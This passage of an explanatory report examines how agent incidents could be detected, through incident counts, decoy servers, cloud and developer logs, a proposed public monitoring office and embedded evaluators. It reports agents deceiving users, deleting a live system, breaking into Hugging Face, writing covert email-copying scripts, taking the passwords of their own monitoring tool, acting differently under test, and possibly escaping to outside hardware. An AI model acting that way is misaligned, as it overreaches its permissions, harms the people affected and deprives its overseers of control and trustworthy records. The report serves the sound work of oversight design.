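Faked screenshots are another risk. Links to shared chats are more reliable because users cannot edit them, but screenshots can show agents working outside a chat window. The researchers told the model to give lower scores to jokes, advertising and implausible claims, and they acknowledge that some fakes may remain.

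The method has a big advantage in speed. A post can appear minutes after an incident, while the EU's code of practice gives developers 2 to 15 days to report a serious one. The method also covers every company's models without needing the companies' permission. But it depends on a user noticing that something is wrong, so it would probably have missed the wiki agents, which were apparently working inside OpenAI with no customer watching.

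### Whether more reports mean more incidents

The Observatory counted 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a rise by a factor of 4.9. The difference is far too large to be chance. But a statistical test can only show that the number of reported incidents rose, and several things affect that number:

reported incidents = agent tasks × share that go wrong × share that users post × share that the filters accept

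Suppose people gave agents twice as many tasks, posted one and a half times as large a share of the failures, and supplied better screenshots, so that the filters accepted 1.36 times as large a share. If the failure rate rose by only 20%, the count would still rise by

2 × 1.2 × 1.5 × 1.36 ≈ 4.9.

These numbers are invented but plausible. Between October and March, developers released several new models for agents, as well as OpenClaw, a popular program for running personal agents.

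Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to allow for growing interest in the subject. Over the same period, posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of 1.7, and negative posts about AI in general by 1.3. The share of filtered posts that contained credible evidence roughly tripled, which makes it unlikely that people were simply complaining more about AI. A constant error rate in the scoring would not explain the rise in credible reports either, because false reports would grow only by the same factor of 1.7 as the filtered posts.

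Neither comparison accounts for the growing use of agents. People who get a bad answer from a chatbot post a complaint, but people whose files are deleted by an agent also post a screenshot of what it did. If people moved from chatbots to agents, the share of posts with good evidence would rise even if each agent behaved as before. The researchers accept that they cannot separate these causes. To calculate a failure rate, they would need to know how many tasks agents carried out, and developers hold those figures.

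The later counts make a steady increase in dangerous behaviour less plausible. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, describes a peak in March, a fall over the next few months and another surge in July. *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents* reports 306 incidents in July, 93.67% more than in June, which implies 158 in June. People very probably did not halve their use of agents between March and June, so either the agents became more reliable or users posted less about their failures.

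Publicity may also explain the rise in July. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI's role soon became known. Users who had read about agents out of control might have been quicker to post their own experiences. The daily counts would be a simple way to check this. If publicity caused the rise, most of it should come after 16 July, and some of the new posts should describe older incidents. If a new model changed the agents' behaviour, the rise should begin with that model's release.

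Several news outlets and databases repeated the July figure, but their reports do not confirm it. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), for example, is an AI-written summary of an article about the same count. An independent measurement would need other data, such as Reddit posts or a developer's records.

The Observatory's claim that its totals are too low is better supported. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* reports more than 1,600 incidents in 2026, most of them posted by software developers who use AI at work. Many people do not use X, cannot share what happens at their employer, or would not recognise an incident. In one case, an agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class so that its user could have the place, and the stranger might never have learned why.

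The count is therefore good evidence that agents disobey and deceive people in ordinary use, and that users documented this more often in March than in October. It is weak evidence that a given agent had become more likely to disobey or deceive people.

### Decoy servers

A decoy server looks like a useful or badly protected system but has no real users, so its owner can treat every outside visit as suspicious. The operator of an ordinary website has to find a few agents among many legitimate visitors. Investigators also own the decoy server, unlike the wiki or urlquery, so they decide what it records.

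TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* reports that the security company Symantec ran such a decoy in the summer of 2026. The decoy posed as an exposed AI service and received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of internet addresses. One visitor was an agent that searched for poorly protected AI systems, stole passwords and installed software that mined cryptocurrency. The agent sent the decoy the complete instructions its makers had given it, so Symantec could read them. Those who investigated the wiki and the Amap requests had no such evidence.

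The instructions also showed that the agent was doing what its builders wanted, so this was not a loss-of-control incident. They had built it to attack other systems and authorised it to take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. Without the instructions, an observer might easily have mistaken it for an agent that had escaped its developer's limits, because both would look like unauthorised requests from an unfamiliar address.

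The number of requests does not show how many agents or attackers there were, because ordinary programs scan the internet all the time and one attacker can use many addresses. Symantec does not say how many groups were behind the requests or how many victims the agent had compromised. Anyone who ran decoys to look for AI agents would still have to distinguish them from ordinary scanning programs.

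An agent may also behave differently if it suspects a decoy. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found models that wrongly assumed an ordinary conversation was a test and adjusted their answers. A passive decoy should distort behaviour less than the false text in the Amap case, but an agent could still suspect it.

The type of decoy also determines which agents it can catch. An exposed AI service attracts thieves who want free computing power. The wiki agents were looking for facts such as tobacco use in the United States in 1990, and would have had little reason to visit such a service. A decoy for them would have to resemble a statistics portal and turn up in ordinary searches. People would then visit it too, so its owner could no longer treat every visitor as suspicious.

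## Which monitoring arrangements could work for AI

A decoy server records only the agents that come to it, and every other record of AI behaviour has gaps too. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), who study AI agents built to attack computer systems, expect attackers to spread their steps over several models and companies. No single observer could then see enough to recognise the attack. Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in faced a similar problem because several organisations each held part of the evidence, according to a brief by the UN's scientific panel on AI that B. Ravindran and Jayat Joshi cite in *The urgency for a large, well-armed AI defence force* (The New Indian Express).

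### Five places to observe an agent

| Observation point | Who owns the record | What it shows | What it misses | Closest earlier network | What access needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's logs | The developer | The agent's task, its steps and often its reasoning | Anything the developer does not log or search for | US reactor data link | A law, or the developer's consent |
| Cloud provider | The cloud company | Which customer's servers contacted which systems, and when | The task, and who approved it | Test ban stations, which host states run | A law or court order, or the company's consent |
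| Services that carry agents' requests | The service | The address requested, the time and sometimes the result | Private requests and agents that use another service | Methane satellites | Nothing for public records; otherwise a law or consent |
| Systems that agents reach | The organisation visited | Logins, files opened and the visitor's internet address | Who ran the agent and why | Neighbourhood monitors near refineries | The owner's consent, and a rule to keep logs |
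| Users | The user, and the platform where the user posts | What the agent did in front of a person | Agents that nobody is watching | Safecast's volunteers | The platform's permission to collect posts |

The most informative records are the hardest for outsiders to get, according to *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a literature review and interviews with 14 specialists in AI, security and open-source investigation. The paper also notes that some developers let business customers switch off the logging of a model's inputs and outputs. Searching existing logs is expensive, with OpenAI's review of its old records reportedly costing more than $500,000 a day. The company had informed over 100 organisations of possible unauthorised activity by the time The Indian Express published *When AI agents slip the leash*.

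A business that uses an AI system may have its own logs. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act requires users of "high-risk" systems to monitor them, keep the logs they control, and report serious incidents, first to the provider and then to the authorities. But the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

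Cloud providers could monitor AI agents because the most capable models need a lot of hardware. A cybersecurity director interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues put the minimum at eight to 16 specialised processors. An agent on an ordinary laptop therefore has to send each step of its reasoning to one of a small number of providers. The director called monitoring this traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today".

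That is one expert's opinion, and nobody seems to have tested it on a real case. Software developers send the same kind of traffic to the same providers all day, so only traffic in unusual amounts or at odd times would stand out. Another interviewee, a security engineer, described years of attempts to flag unusual behaviour automatically and said "we never really succeeded at that". Bollinger and colleagues write that outsiders could use the method without special access, but they also acknowledge that cloud companies can see the relevant traces and are unlikely to share them voluntarily. A cloud company may also have a stake in the result, as Tencent did in the Amap case.

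European law does little to help outside experts get access. The AI Act's scientific panel can raise concerns about general-purpose models, but *The Law of Stop* notes that the panel cannot compel access on its own or require anyone to act. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that supervision and enforcement fall almost entirely on the EU's AI Office and national authorities. An expert who suspected a developer's agents of entering other systems would have to persuade one of these bodies to investigate.

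### Where the comparison with radiation fails

Radiation probes in Bavaria and Finland both measure in microsieverts per hour, but hazardous AI behaviour has no comparable unit. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no common framework for recognising a loss of control and no clear threshold for an emergency response. The American agencies have since proposed a definition for deciding whether an event counts, but it does not measure how serious the event is.

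The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out a scale from 0 to 5 based on seven warning signs, including deception, avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources without permission. At level 0, nobody has observed any of these signs, and at level 1 they have appeared only in research or controlled tests. Levels 2 to 4 cover incidents in real use, from isolated cases to widespread ones with measurable harm. At level 5, control has failed and the harm is hard to contain.

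The Hugging Face break-in shows how hard the scale is to apply. The agents were taking a test, which suggests level 1, but they broke into a real company's systems, which suggests level 4. The levels also describe the state of the world more than a single event, so analysts could not use them to compare two incidents as they would compare two dose rates.

Time may be a better unit of measurement. An opinion article, Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, proposes that control over an operation has failed when the people responsible cannot stop or contain it in the time the task allows. An inspector could order a stop and measure how long the agent continued to act, using records the agent could not alter. When UK AISI noticed unusual data transfers during its July test, it ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. This would measure how well people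 can stop a system, but not how likely the system is to do something dangerous.

Radiation also spreads beyond the site's fence, while dangerous AI behaviour may leave no trace outside the company. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November. An agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but it never ran them. Only someone with access to OpenAI's records could have known. An agent can also do harm while staying within its permissions. In December 2025, an Amazon coding agent that had been given a routine bug to fix deleted and rebuilt a live system. Customers could see the 13-hour outage that followed, but not what had caused it.

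An AI agent can adapt to monitoring, whereas a radioactive cloud does not change course when a government publishes a map of its probes. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that models adjust their behaviour when they detect a test, and some of the agents in the Amap case apparently found the volunteers' account of their activity. An agent may also get into the monitoring system. In The New Indian Express' *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, Ravindran and Joshi write that agents at one developer obtained administrator access to a research cluster and the passwords for the security tool meant to monitor them.

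Even a complete record of an action may not show who was responsible for it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 public documents about agents, such as research papers and engineering notes. Of these, 40 clearly identified the agent's tools and 37 clearly described monitoring or traces. But a record that an agent used a service does not show who authorised that use or whether anyone checked the result. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose giving agents digital identifiers that are hard to forge, and requiring or encouraging power companies and other critical infrastructure operators to use them. An attacker's agent would not present its real identifier, but operators could refuse or closely watch any agent without one.

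Models that people run on their own hardware may escape all but the last observation points. They send nothing to a developer or cloud company, and Bollinger and colleagues estimate that they leave close to zero outside traces. People have also removed the safeguards from some of these models. The paper cites an analysis in which such modified versions complied with 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for ordinary downloadable models.

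Experts disagree about how serious this gap is. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, told Hürriyet Daily News that an agent could move to hardware outside its developer's control, where nobody could switch it off. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, replied that today's best models need huge data centres and that few places could host them. His reply is convincing for an escaped frontier model, but less reassuring if an attacker downloads a somewhat weaker model and runs it on suitable servers they already own. The main evidence would then come from the organisations that such an agent visits and any decoys it encounters.

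### A design from detection to publication

No existing body covers all five observation points, but the older networks offer parts for one. Imagine a country that creates a public office for AI monitoring. It might work like this:

1. Cloud companies and web services apply an agreed rule to their own records. The rule could flag automated visitors that are refused access and then try another way in, which Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express should be a red flag. The company sends the office the time, the addresses at both ends and the rule that applied, but no content.
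2. The office looks for a matching record from a different owner, such as the access log of the system the visitor tried to enter. If it finds none within 30 days, it deletes the report.
3. Certified outside investigators can submit their own findings. The office approves their methods, lets them see flagged records under a confidentiality contract, and withdraws certification from anyone who repeatedly submits faulty data.
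4. An analyst examines each match. If it looks real, the office warns the organisation the same day and orders the cloud company to identify its customer.
5. The office notifies the developer, which must preserve its logs and has five days to reply whether the agent was its own and what its task was.
6. Thirty days later, the office publishes the incident with the developer's name and reply, or notes that it did not reply. It withholds technical details until the organisation has fixed the flaw.

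The matching rule comes from Germany's radiation network, the certification from EPA's Super Emitter Program, and the 30-day delay from the UN's methane alerts. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose pooling records in a similar way, through an international exchange for developers and cloud companies with a standard alert format. There is also now a working precedent for certifying outsiders. Safecast announced that its Radnote radiation sensors had been certified for official use in Ukraine, so their readings can be released through official channels.

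Services Australia learned of the Medicare breach after 83 days, and the public learned of it after 97. If the office had found a match on the first day, it could have warned Services Australia that day and told the public about a month later. But that would have required a participating company to flag the agent's requests and the portal's log to record them as suspicious.

The number of false alarms would determine whether the office could work at all. Suppose that participating companies handle 100 million agent tasks a day, and that ten of these involve a serious attempt to enter a system without permission. The rule flags eight of the ten, and also one harmless task in 10,000:

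100,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 10,000 false alarms a day.

Only about one report in 1,250 would be real. If an analyst could examine two reports a day, the office would need about 5,000 analysts.

Now suppose a matching record exists for six of the eight real reports, but for only one false alarm in 1,000. The office would receive

6 real + 10 false = 16 reports a day,

which eight analysts could handle. In return, it would miss four of the ten real attempts instead of two.

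This assumes that false alarms are independent, but they would not be. When a popular website changes its login page, thousands of harmless agents may fail and try again, and both the website and the cloud company will record the repeated attempts. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 false alarms come from such events, and half of those 100 have a matching record. That adds 50 false reports a day, bringing the total number of reports to 66. The office would then need 33 analysts, and only one report in 11 would be real.

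Analysts could group reports about the same website and dismiss them together, much as the German duty officer checks the weather radar for rain. But a real swarm of agents may also converge on a single website, as happened to the German wiki. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend using AI to sort alerts, which would reduce the analysts' work. However, a model that misjudged one kind of incident might dismiss it every time, so people should still examine a random sample of the alerts it rejects.

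All these figures are invented. The false-alarm rate matters most, and a pilot could measure it before a government gave the office any power over developers. The calculation also leaves out behaviour that outside companies don't record, such as the email scripts at OpenAI, and someone has to look inside the developer to find it.

### Evaluators inside the developers

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works at a developer's offices with roughly the same access as an employee. Inspectors already work on site at nuclear plants, banks and meat producers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that most outside testing has examined finished models through an external connection, which reveals little about how a developer monitors and restricts the AI agents it uses internally.

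There have been two trials. In March 2026, one employee of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not question the model involved or directly access relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

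The first trial supports embedding more strongly, because METR found the weaknesses before an incident exposed them. The second suggests that a brief visit after an accident is not enough. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend continuous assessment, in which evaluators can get any information they request unless the developer gives a specific reason to refuse. The evaluators would examine how the developer monitors its agents, what it allows them to do, and whether its models deceive people or cheat on tasks.

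The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information but not findings that were merely embarrassing, and the evaluators would state whether a redaction affected their conclusions. They would report serious problems to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body. As the practice matures, they could also go to a government body if the developer failed to act.

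The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host embedded evaluators. But companies can usually withdraw such promises, and they may reduce the access they offer. Ravindran and Joshi write that the time UK AISI gets to test models before release has reportedly fallen from five weeks to five days.

David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, objects that private evaluators have a conflict of interest. The Hindustan Times article *Companies need to prove their safety measures work* agrees and adds that even an independent auditor sees only what the company allows. It calls for continuous access that the company cannot withdraw, and for government investment instead of a private arrangement between developers and non-profits.

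Charnock and colleagues want developers and evaluators to agree in advance on access rights and the evaluators' independence. That helps, but each developer would still choose its own evaluator. Governments could instead assign embedded evaluators at random and pay them, as the researchers in Gujarat did with auditors. Few organisations have the skills, however, so there might be only two or three to choose from. The Chinese monitoring contracts suggest that evaluators should also do no other business with the developer.

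Embedded evaluators would complement the public office. If a developer told the office that an agent was not its own, an evaluator could check the claim against the developer's internal logs.

### Who should own the instruments and pay for them

Ravindran and Joshi want India to have instruments that do not belong to AI companies. Without them, they argue, a country depends on the companies' good faith both to detect an incident, as in the Indian cases, and to report it. *AI safety cannot be left to Silicon Valley*, an editorial in The Indian Express, cites governments' failure to detect agents in their own systems and similarly argues that voluntary reporting cannot replace independent oversight.

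They propose two separate capabilities. One would test whether a developer's safeguards contain its agents, through a technical task force in or alongside the planned IndiaAI Safety Institute. The other would look for traces of agents and reconstruct incidents from the logs of the developer, the network and the victim. They also want the government to search for exposed passwords and other weaknesses in banking and public services before agents find them.

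Instruments outside the developer could have detected the Indian visits, because the agents left the company's systems, but not the unused email scripts. Ravindran and Joshi accept that investigators would also need the developers' logs, so detection under their proposal would not be fully independent. Monitoring by companies is also incomplete, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). Most existing rules and standards make developers and the businesses that use AI responsible for monitoring it, but users, auditors, researchers and public databases can reveal incidents that a company's own monitoring misses.

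Bollinger and colleagues propose an international monitoring body that governments, universities, non-profits and individuals could contribute to. It would watch for warning signs and share them, but would not regulate companies or manage emergencies. They consider sustained funding from outside the AI industry the most useful step anyone could take now. The body has to be able to criticise developers without risking its budget, and it has to compete with them for staff.

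The money would come mainly from philanthropic foundations, which can commit for longer than most governments. The paper acknowledges that foundations are not accountable to voters, have their own views about AI risk and may lose interest.

Industry funding may be acceptable if the industry cannot withhold it. A statutory fee on AI developers, like the one on nuclear reactors in Illinois, could pay for a national office indefinitely. An international body would find such a fee harder to collect, so foundation money may be the realistic way to start one.

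### Poor security or rogue AI

Some experts think it is wrong to describe what happened in 2026 as AI escaping control. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Hürriyet Daily News that the agents did what developers had trained them to do, and that the security of their test environments was "extremely lax". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, criticised OpenAI and called the Hugging Face break-in negligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* quotes Salvatore Stolfo as saying that none of these models "went rogue", because they pursued the goals they were given.

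If they are right, money should go first to better containment and tighter permissions. The Indian cases support this, since the agents used passwords that organisations had left exposed. Changing a password costs much less than running a monitoring office and also keeps out human criminals.

Monitoring would still be necessary if the critics' explanation is right. Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure, whatever the agents' motives were. A benzene sampler likewise measures a leak whether a corroded pipe or a careless worker caused it. If developers are negligent, outsiders have even more reason to want their own evidence.

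Infosecurity Magazine also distinguishes two kinds of failure. Anthropic's models reached real systems through a misconfigured test environment, while OpenAI's reportedly found and exploited an unknown vulnerability. Ordinary care would probably have prevented the first failure, but it would protect less well against the second, because a company cannot repair a flaw it does not know about. A monitoring office should therefore record what an agent did and what it was allowed to do, and leave the reasons for its behaviour to later research.

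Arora argues that a monitoring system is only as good as the boundary it checks against, and many organisations never specify what their agents may do. He expects current systems to miss slow, persistent attempts, coordination between several agents, agents that edit their own logs, and the use of a permitted tool for an unintended purpose. A written list of permissions would help with the misuse of permitted tools, and records that the agent cannot change would help with edited logs.

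### Privacy, trade secrets and secret methods

Records of what agents do often also show what people do. An agent may be working with its user's medical questions or business plans. Even if the records leave out the content, an internet address and a list of websites can identify someone. In the example above, the office would receive 10,000 reports a day about harmless tasks, some of them from private individuals.

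The office could answer much of this objection by deleting reports that have no match and asking for a customer's identity only after an analyst has examined the case. It would then identify at most a few dozen customers a day. A court or an independent reviewer should have to approve those requests, because a government could otherwise use the office to track its critics. Identifiers for agents would raise the same problem, since linking an agent's visits to different websites may also reveal its user's habits. There is no complete answer yet, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues sensibly recommend more research on technology that protects privacy in such a system.

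Developers reasonably fear for their trade secrets, especially when outsiders work in their offices. Charnock and colleagues reply that a company can supervise evaluators, keep them away from unrelated work, and limit what they take off site. It can also vet them and bar them for a time from joining a competitor. Companies may also worry that evaluators will find something that leads to a lawsuit. Clear rules on redaction and on legal demands for documents would reduce that risk, but they should not remove it, because a company should not be able to use a confidentiality clause to hide that it has broken the law.

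The security objection is the hardest to answer. If the office published its detection rules, attackers could design agents to avoid them, and future models might learn about them from training data. Bollinger and colleagues admit there is "no clean solution". They publish their general approach and suggest sharing detailed signatures only with a restricted group of specialists. The monitoring body would also be a target for spies, and possibly for AI systems, because it would collect evidence about many companies.

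But secret rules would make it hard for outsiders to check the office's findings, a problem already seen with the nuclear test ban network. The office could publish its results and error rates but keep its current rules and the locations of its decoys secret. It could release each rule after replacing it, so that other researchers could test whether that rule's alarms had been justified. In the meantime, certified investigators could examine the current rules. This arrangement would give agents less to learn from, though a capable agent might still work out some rules by noticing which of its attempts drew a response.
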